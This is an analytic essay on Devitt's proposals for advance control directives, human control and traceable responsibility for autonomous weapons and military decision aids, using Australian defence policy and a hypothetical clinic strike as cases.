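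Devitt acknowledges that medicine's experience with advance directives is a warning about plans of this kind. She cites the palliative-care physician Sean Morrison, who reports in *Advance Directives/Care Planning* (2020) that 80 systematic reviews covering more than 1,660 studies found only limited, low-quality evidence that advance directives and care planning change outcomes. In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (2021), Morrison, Meier and Arnold add five large trials, with about 15,000 patients and nursing-home residents in all, that found no meaningful difference in patients' quality of life or in whether their care matched their goals.

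Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues, in *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, share Morrison's disappointment with the research but reject his conclusion. Some groups seem to benefit from advance care planning. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and effectiveness of advance care planning in hospitalized older adults*, reviewed 11 studies of heart-failure patients and found that planning made them more likely to choose and receive hospice care. The evidence is also better for people with dementia, according to *Advance directives among cognitively impaired persons who had an amyloid PET scan*.

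Devitt replies that autonomous systems are not human beings and that people can limit them. A military could plan for a small set of functions, and the machine could not change its mind or depart from what the commander authorised. How well this works depends on why medical directives fail, which is sometimes because staff don't follow them. *Acknowledgement and use of advance care directives and goals of care* describes an Australian emergency department that did not respect the wishes of some patients who had refused life support in legally binding documents. A working gun would operate within its settings, so it would not fail for this reason.

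But Morrison, Meier and Arnold also found that many directives are too vague or too prescriptive to help when they are needed. The problem is worse for a weapon beyond human reach, because it follows its instructions even when they don't fit the situation, and no one is available to decide instead. When a patient's directive doesn't fit, a doctor can ask the family, and the three physicians recommend that patients appoint someone they trust to make decisions with the doctors at the time.

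The restriction to a few functions is therefore the stronger part of Devitt's reply. A gun that fires only at fast, low objects over open water for 12 hours will encounter few unforeseen situations, while a drone searching a town for fighters will encounter many, and following its instructions won't help it handle them.

Devitt treats the machine's inability to deviate as a safeguard, but people sometimes deviate for good reasons. Even the frigate could face a situation nobody planned for. Suppose the pilot of a damaged friendly jet with a dead radio flies low and fast towards the ship, hoping to ditch beside it. The jet meets every trigger condition, so the gun fires. A human gunner who saw smoke coming from the engine might have waited. People can also choose not to kill when the law would let them, and no list of legal limits will make a machine do that. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany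 and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even if these follow the rules of war better than humans do.

Devitt knows that plans fare badly in war. She cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. She proposes writing far more options into a machine's orders than a human subordinate would need. She also wants planners to consider inaction, such as whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded boat. This helps only with situations that someone has imagined. A planner could set the weapon to stop whenever its readings match no scenario. That is sensible for a drone looking for targets, but a frigate's gun that holds fire in those cases may let a missile through.

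An enemy will look for the gaps. One who learned the frigate's speed threshold could send missiles that fly just under that speed, or send cheap, fast decoys until the gun ran out of ammunition. Devitt recommends combining independent sensors, so that fooling one is not enough, but warns that an inventive enemy could plant false evidence in several kinds of data at once.

### Signing and taking the blame

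A signed directive also gives investigators an obvious person to blame. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that the US Navy initially blamed the crew, though later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. If the captain had signed a document authorising that software's behaviour, the Navy could have blamed the captain even more easily.

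Devitt's proposal offers some protection against this. The directive separates the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. A higher commander would generally have to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. If staff withheld test results from the captain, the record of what they showed her would be evidence in her favour. Devitt considers making a team collectively responsible, but thinks the legitimacy of actions in war depends on tying them to specific people.

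The procedure lacks a way for the commander to refuse. The frigate's captain cannot inspect the manufacturer's code, and if she won't sign, she may damage her career or leave the convoy poorly defended. Devitt holds that a coerced commander is not responsible, so by Devitt's own standard a signature means little unless the captain could have withheld it. Devitt does not describe what should happen when a commander objects. A navy could fix this by recording the objections and requiring whoever overrules them to sign instead.

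### Are limits enough?

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) thinks that limits set beforehand can amount to meaningful human control, even if nobody supervises each shot, because people still set the rules the weapon follows. A thermostat adjusts the heating by itself, but still according to its owner's wishes. Operators can likewise restrict a weapon's range, ammunition, sensors, targets, and time and place of use. In one of Wood's examples, an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, so its operators should keep it away from building sites. In his view, a weapon extends its operators' will as long as they know it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and assumes that states act in good faith.

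Wood sets a low bar for control. On this account, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls the gun, even though firing it that way is criminal. Operators who send out the anti-tank weapon at night, knowing that it might hit a bulldozer, likewise control it if it does. This is a good argument against a responsibility gap, because the operators cannot blame the machine, but it doesn't settle how much risk they may impose on the bulldozer's driver. Devitt's procedure is more useful here, since the commander has to state the expected conditions and an acceptable level of risk in advance.

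The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, want stricter control. They rank weapons by how much humans do:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
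4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement.

By default, they would require level 1 or 2 for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, depending on the target, the setting and the technology. The frigate's gun could qualify for level 4, because it only defends against incoming objects. They would rule out level 5 unless the area and time were limited tightly enough to reliably trace each targeting decision to a human.

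Their main reason is that conditions change after launch. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, and in that time the enemy could move a radar next to a school. A commander who signed a directive that morning would not know. Amoroso and Tamburrini want humans to catch a weapon's errors, be accountable for crimes and make the moral decision to kill. A directive can identify who is accountable and perhaps express a human decision to kill, but it doesn't let anyone catch an error while the weapon is out of reach.

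British practice gives their view some support. An early version of the Brimstone missile could search for targets by itself inside an area that an operator chose. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let people select targets with a laser.

Their solution works less well for the frigate. Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that supervising very fast machines can become a formality, and that people trust a machine too readily when all they can do is override it. With six missiles a minute away, an officer who can only switch the gun off adds little. A navy would do better to have the captain set the gun's limits in a directive and make an officer responsible for switching it off when conditions no longer match the directive, for example when friendly jets enter the area. For a weapon that searches for targets for hours,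 Amoroso and Tamburrini have the stronger case. Someone could usually check each target in time if the radio link held, and sparing that person the work is a poor reason to let the weapon choose.

### What militaries already do

No state or armed force is known to have adopted Devitt's directive. She uses Australia as a case study but notes that it has not committed to the idea. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the Dutch government has come closest, arguing that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this argument for targets that planners have already located, but not for ones that turn up later.

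Some warships already use something similar to the trigger conditions in a directive. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ship combat-system manuals, refers to "doctrine" that crews enter by hand to select and adjust automatic responses to threats. It also requires the manuals to explain the system's capabilities and limitations, partly to help crews develop that doctrine. Devitt would add to this practice the slowed-down rehearsal, the lawyers and a signed record of why the frigate's captain chose those settings.

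The nearest American policy is the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war (quoted in Scharre 2023). These duties are much less specific than a signed plan for each mission. The policy exempts autonomous cyber capabilities, although Devitt lists counter-cyber operations among the less controversial uses for her directives.

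## Keeping responsibility traceable from design to after-action review

By the time a commander signs an advance control directive, other people have determined much of what the weapon will do. Engineers have chosen its training data, testers have chosen the test conditions, and officials have bought it and written the course for its operators. A mistake by any of them can kill someone years later. In *Bad, mad, and cooked*, Devitt (2022) cites four reasons the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave in 1996 for why computers weaken accountability: many people contribute to each system, developers excuse bugs as inevitable, users blame the machine, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Investigators who examine only the moment of firing will miss most of the people who shaped the outcome.

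### A missed clinic

In 2019 Australia said at the UN talks on autonomous weapons that its system of control has nine stages, starting with the laws that apply before design and ending with evaluation after use. Devitt uses this system as a case study and notes that it requires an auditable trail of decisions. She also wants commanders to take part in design, while they can still influence a weapon's limits and safeguards.

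Suppose an aircrew is about to strike a building where trucks have been unloading at night. The crew use a decision aid that warns them of protected sites such as hospitals. The aid gives no warning, an officer approves the strike, and the building turns out to be a clinic with a dusty red crescent on its roof. The stage names below are Australia's, and the rest of the example is invented.

| Stage | Record to keep | What it reveals about the clinic |
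|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Rules for using the aid | Staff must also check a no-strike list |
| 2. Design and development | Training data and design choices | 4,000 images of red crosses and 150 of red crescents, none of them dusty |
| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Test conditions, results and legal advice | The aid found 96% of symbols in clear images, and a tester recommended a desert trial |
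| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | Who accepted the remaining risks | A project manager accepted the aid without the desert trial |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Why planners chose the aid | They read a summary that gave only the 96% figure |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | Settings, and who changed them | An officer raised the confidence needed for an alert from 50% to 70%, to cut false alarms |
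| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Who trained, and on which version | The crew practised only on clean symbols |
| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Target checks and authorisation | The aid gave the roof symbol 62% confidence and stayed silent, and nobody checked the list |
| 9. After-action evaluation | Findings and changes | Investigators replay the strike and order new training images |

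Investigators would start with the strike, and if they stopped there, they would blame the officer who approved it without checking the list. But the settings log shows that the aid would have raised an alert at the original threshold. The test report shows that someone had foreseen the problem and the project manager went ahead without solving it.

Devitt defines recklessness as foreseeing a harm and doing nothing to prevent it, and negligence as failing to consider a probable harm. Records help investigators tell the two apart by showing what people knew. Without a record of the tester's recommendation, the manager's decision might look like an honest mistake. But records cannot show what the manager ought to have done. Perhaps the desert trial would have taken six months, and crews without the aid would have hit more clinics in the meantime. To judge the manager, investigators also need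 a standard for how much testing is enough.

### Five questions and a workshop

Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, give developers of military AI five areas to examine, each with a question:

- **Responsibility:** who is responsible for the AI?
- **Governance:** how do people control it?
- **Trust:** what would justify trusting it?
- **Law:** how can a military use it lawfully?
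- **Traceability:** how does the organisation record what it does?

For traceability, they want organisations to be able to "rewind" a decision after something goes wrong. This means keeping the AI's training data, design assumptions, test results and a record of its actions. The training and expertise of the people involved should also be open to scrutiny. Auditors must be able to understand all this, and the public should see it where appropriate. Australian law already obliges government departments to keep records of certain decisions, and the authors expect that duty to cover decisions by AI.

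Good records are little use if the people who need them never see them. The report gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose automated flight-control software caused hundreds of deaths; operators and testing authorities did not know enough about it. In the clinic case, the tester's recommendation was on file, but the planners saw only the summary.

The report accepts that some of an AI's reasoning may stay opaque, as some human reasoning does, and lets whoever certifies or buys a system decide how much explanation to require. It also leaves open whether the developer, the user or the system itself must supply the evidence. A contract would have to settle this, because the manufacturer of the clinic aid holds the training images and the military holds the settings log, and investigators might otherwise never see both.

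The five questions came out of a workshop in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019, which drew 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants could post hypotheses on an online platform, attach evidence for or against them, and vote. Only 56 people used it. They posted 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, and the evidence ranged from Wikipedia articles to peer-reviewed research. A hypothesis qualified if more than 80% of voters agreed with it and it had more than two pieces of evidence, more than 11 contributors and an evidence-weight score above 7. The organisers combined the qualifying hypotheses with existing ethics frameworks and advice from defence officials to produce 20 topics, which they grouped under the five questions.

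This procedure favoured ideas that few people disputed. Evidence against a hypothesis cancelled out evidence for it, so a contested claim scored close to zero however much evidence there was. A proposal to ban weapons that target people would probably have failed for this reason. The organisers also left command out of the areas for discussion because it overlapped with the others, although they acknowledged significant evidence that AI would affect command most.

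Devitt had helped design the platform, BetterBeliefs, and was chief executive of the company that licensed it. The report declares this interest and states that the organisers used the platform free of charge, that her employer had approved its use and that she had told participants about her role. It presents the participants' views, has no official standing, and recommends further workshops. It is better evidence of what people around Australian defence could agree on in 2019 than of what makes military AI safe.

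### The tools and two case studies

The report offers three tools. In the checklist, a project team describes the military setting, the decisions the AI supports, how the AI works with human operators, the safeguards against misuse, the ethical framework, the experts consulted and the testing. In the risk matrix, the team lists each risk with an action, a deadline, a responsible person and a current status. On larger projects with higher ethical risk, the contractor also writes a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, which explains how the contractor will answer the five questions, when it will test the system and how it will supervise subcontractors. The report gives no figure for the level of risk that triggers this plan.

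The matrix would have helped most with the clinic. A row for "misses dirty or damaged symbols" would have listed the person responsible, and it would still have been open when the project manager accepted the aid. The manager would then have had to close it or accept the risk in writing.

In 2023 Devitt's research centre, Trusted Autonomous Systems, published a longer Responsible AI in Defence toolkit. As Devitt describes it, a team works through eight headings, including the data the AI will receive in use, the people or things it will affect, and its place in the system of control.

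Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in a case study also titled *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, describe how a team built Athena AI, the decision aid that Devitt helped develop. Athena flags civilians, protected symbols, injured people and signs of surrender. A former military legal officer supplied scenarios, and lawyers, philosophers and engineers turned them into a 70-page legal and ethical framework that the team reviews every six months. The developers can trace each neural network to its training data, its settings and its results on footage not used in training.

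Investigators would want these records from the second and third stages of the clinic case. But the study reports no error rates, so it cannot show that the process made Athena more accurate. Bornstein, who worked for Athena AI, co-wrote the study, as did Devitt. Some of the method's tools also came out of the Athena project, so the project could not test them independently.

In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) applied the method to an imagined command system based on Allied Impact, research software developed by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used Allied Impact to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, which would normally take about 68 people. The software can show where its recommendations came from, and it takes the operator through nine steps before a weapon is released.

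The project had one full-time position for three months. It found that Defence had policy gaps in accountability for decisions made by or with AI, in training, and in data management, and warned that these could do serious operational damage. It also advised developers that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not be the best if a less efficient one is closer to how people ought to decide. The policy gaps matter more as crews shrink, because one person overseeing 17 vehicles will depend heavily on what the software shows.

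### One commander or many hands

Devitt's two chapters on responsibility emphasise different parties. In the chapter on command, Devitt relies on the legal view that a weapon remains under command if a specific person directs it and is accountable for what it does. In the chapter on operators, Devitt holds the military organisation morally responsible as well. Investigators who followed the command chapter after the clinic strike would look for the commander who answers for it. If they followed the operators chapter, they would look at everyone who helped put a poorly tested aid in the aircraft, and at the institution those people worked for.

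Both views can be right if answering for an outcome is different from being to blame for it. A government minister answers to parliament for officials' mistakes. The commander could likewise have a duty to explain the strike, help the victims and start an inquiry, even if the project manager was more at fault. The operators chapter draws on the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which distinguishes causing an event, being morally answerable for it, being legally liable, having a duty to act, and being trustworthy. People tend to punish whoever answers, though, so a commander can end up in a moral crumple zone.

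The Australian philosopher Seumas Miller describes shared blame without treating the organisation as a moral agent. In his view, collective responsibility is joint responsibility, which means that people who act together towards a common end are each responsible for their own part and jointly responsible for the result. In a battle, gunners, pilots and infantry do different things that together win the position, and a large organisation is built from many layers of joint action like this. On this account, saying that the military is responsible means that particular people in it are responsible together.

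On this view, the manager, the planners and the officer in the clinic case shared the aim of hitting fighters while sparing protected sites, and each did part of the job badly. Devitt could adopt this view and avoid the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt. She could still treat the commander as answerable, as one member of the group with a special duty.

The account is less helpful when everyone has done their part reasonably. Suppose the testers had met the agreed standard, the new threshold was sensible, and the officer had checked a no-strike list that was a day out of date. The patients would still be dead, and it would be hard to find anyone at fault. A military could reduce such cases by making someone responsible for checking how the parts work together and looking for dangerous combinations. It can also compensate the families and change its procedures without finding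 a culprit.

Records alone are not enough to settle who is to blame. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), accountability also requires identifiable people, a body that can question them, and possible consequences. A complete log of the clinic strike would show what happened and who had which duties, but someone with the power to act on the answer would still have to ask the project manager why the desert trial never took place.

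### What Australian Defence now requires

Devitt and Copeland pointed out in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (2021) that Australia had no AI governance framework specifically for defence. They proposed building the workshop's tools into the way Defence buys equipment, so that companies would deal with legal and ethical risks before a purchase.

The Australian Department of Defence adopted its own rules in March 2026. Its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* require every AI capability to have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for its actions and outcomes. The role passes to another officer as the capability moves from development into service, and officials must document each handover. Before handing over, the officer must record and accept the system's risks and limits and explain them to the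 next officer. The officer stays accountable after delegating a task, and everyone else stays accountable for their own contribution.

This nearly combines Devitt's two positions, that one person is accountable at each stage and that many people share responsibility. If officials had followed the policy in the clinic case, the handover would have shown that the desert trial was missing. But the policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, sponsors and design authorities, who oversee equipment. The commander who uses the aid may be someone else, so an inquiry could still find two people who each think the other should be held accountable.

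The policy requires the relationship between an AI's inputs and outputs to be traceable, but it does not require Devitt's checklist, matrix or assurance plan. It also sets no log format, retention period or penalty for failing to keep logs. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, argues that the policy supplies principles without an operational standard. In the article's hypothetical example, an officer has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's software. The officer has never seen how the ally built or tested the software, so the records Australia would need may be held in another country.

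The article suggests that a unit's record of each such strike should list the AI model, its confidence, the checks on the target and any doubts about the training data. Aina Turillazzi, in The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), likewise calls for a way to audit important decisions made with AI. She cites Article 36 as a requirement for informed human judgement in targeting, but it only obliges states to review weapons, so an audit of decisions would cover something that a weapons review does not.

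Updates make weapons reviews harder because old test results may no longer describe the software in use. A manufacturer might retrain the clinic aid to recognise dusty crescents and accidentally make it worse at recognising crosses. The Cove proposes a rule requiring a new review when a model changes. The Australian Department of Defence tells staff to seek legal advice early on whether AI in a weapon needs a review and at which stages. This allows for later reviews but does not require one after an update. It is also unsettled how far the duty to review covers decision aids.

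Outsiders will see little of this. Parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General can examine Defence, but the government exempted defence and intelligence bodies when it ordered agencies in 2024 to publish statements on their use of AI, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*. A family that lost someone in the clinic would probably depend on the military to investigate itself.

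### What traceability costs

Australia's allies also look beyond the moment of firing, but they describe the human role differently. Britain asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO for clear human responsibility, while the American directive requires human judgement. According to The Cove, Australia has not chosen among these approaches in its published doctrine. All of them allow human judgement during design and planning, so each needs records from those stages to show that someone exercised it.

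Companies exercise some of that judgement. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that human oversight is weak if a supplier controls which options the software offers, which actions it blocks and how it behaves by default. An officer might choose freely from a list of targets and never learn that the supplier's settings had removed a warning. The state would still be legally accountable for the strike. A useful audit trail therefore has to include the supplier's choices, which companies may want to keep secret.

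Responsibility is harder to trace when machines learn in the field. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026), whose author's company develops such machines, argues that electronic jammers that adapt to new signals cannot meet the traceability rule. Officials who must answer for a jammer's behaviour may refuse to field one they cannot predict, leaving troops exposed to drones. The author would judge officials by how well they tested and supervised the system, much as militaries judge soldiers by whether they acted reasonably.

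The objection is strong if "traceable" means that someone must explain how billions of parameters turned a signal into a response. A more modest reading would require Defence to save the signal, the response and a copy of the model as it was at the time. Investigators could then rerun the event without fully understanding the model. Keeping many versions would take storage space and discipline, but it would give officials evidence that they had tested and supervised the system properly.

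*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) supports keeping explanation separate from recording. Common explanation tools deal with one prediction at a time, while investigators need the sequence of decisions and the reasons for choosing one action over another. The paper's software records these as a warehouse robot works. It adds 0.1 milliseconds to each decision, about 1% of the available computing budget, so recording need not slow a machine much. Weapons in combat face jamming, damage and lost radio links that a warehouse robot does not, so recording could slow them more. The software also failed to record a complete trace for 2% of decisions. According to the paper, these may include unusual, safety-critical cases, which are the ones an inquiry would most need to reconstruct.
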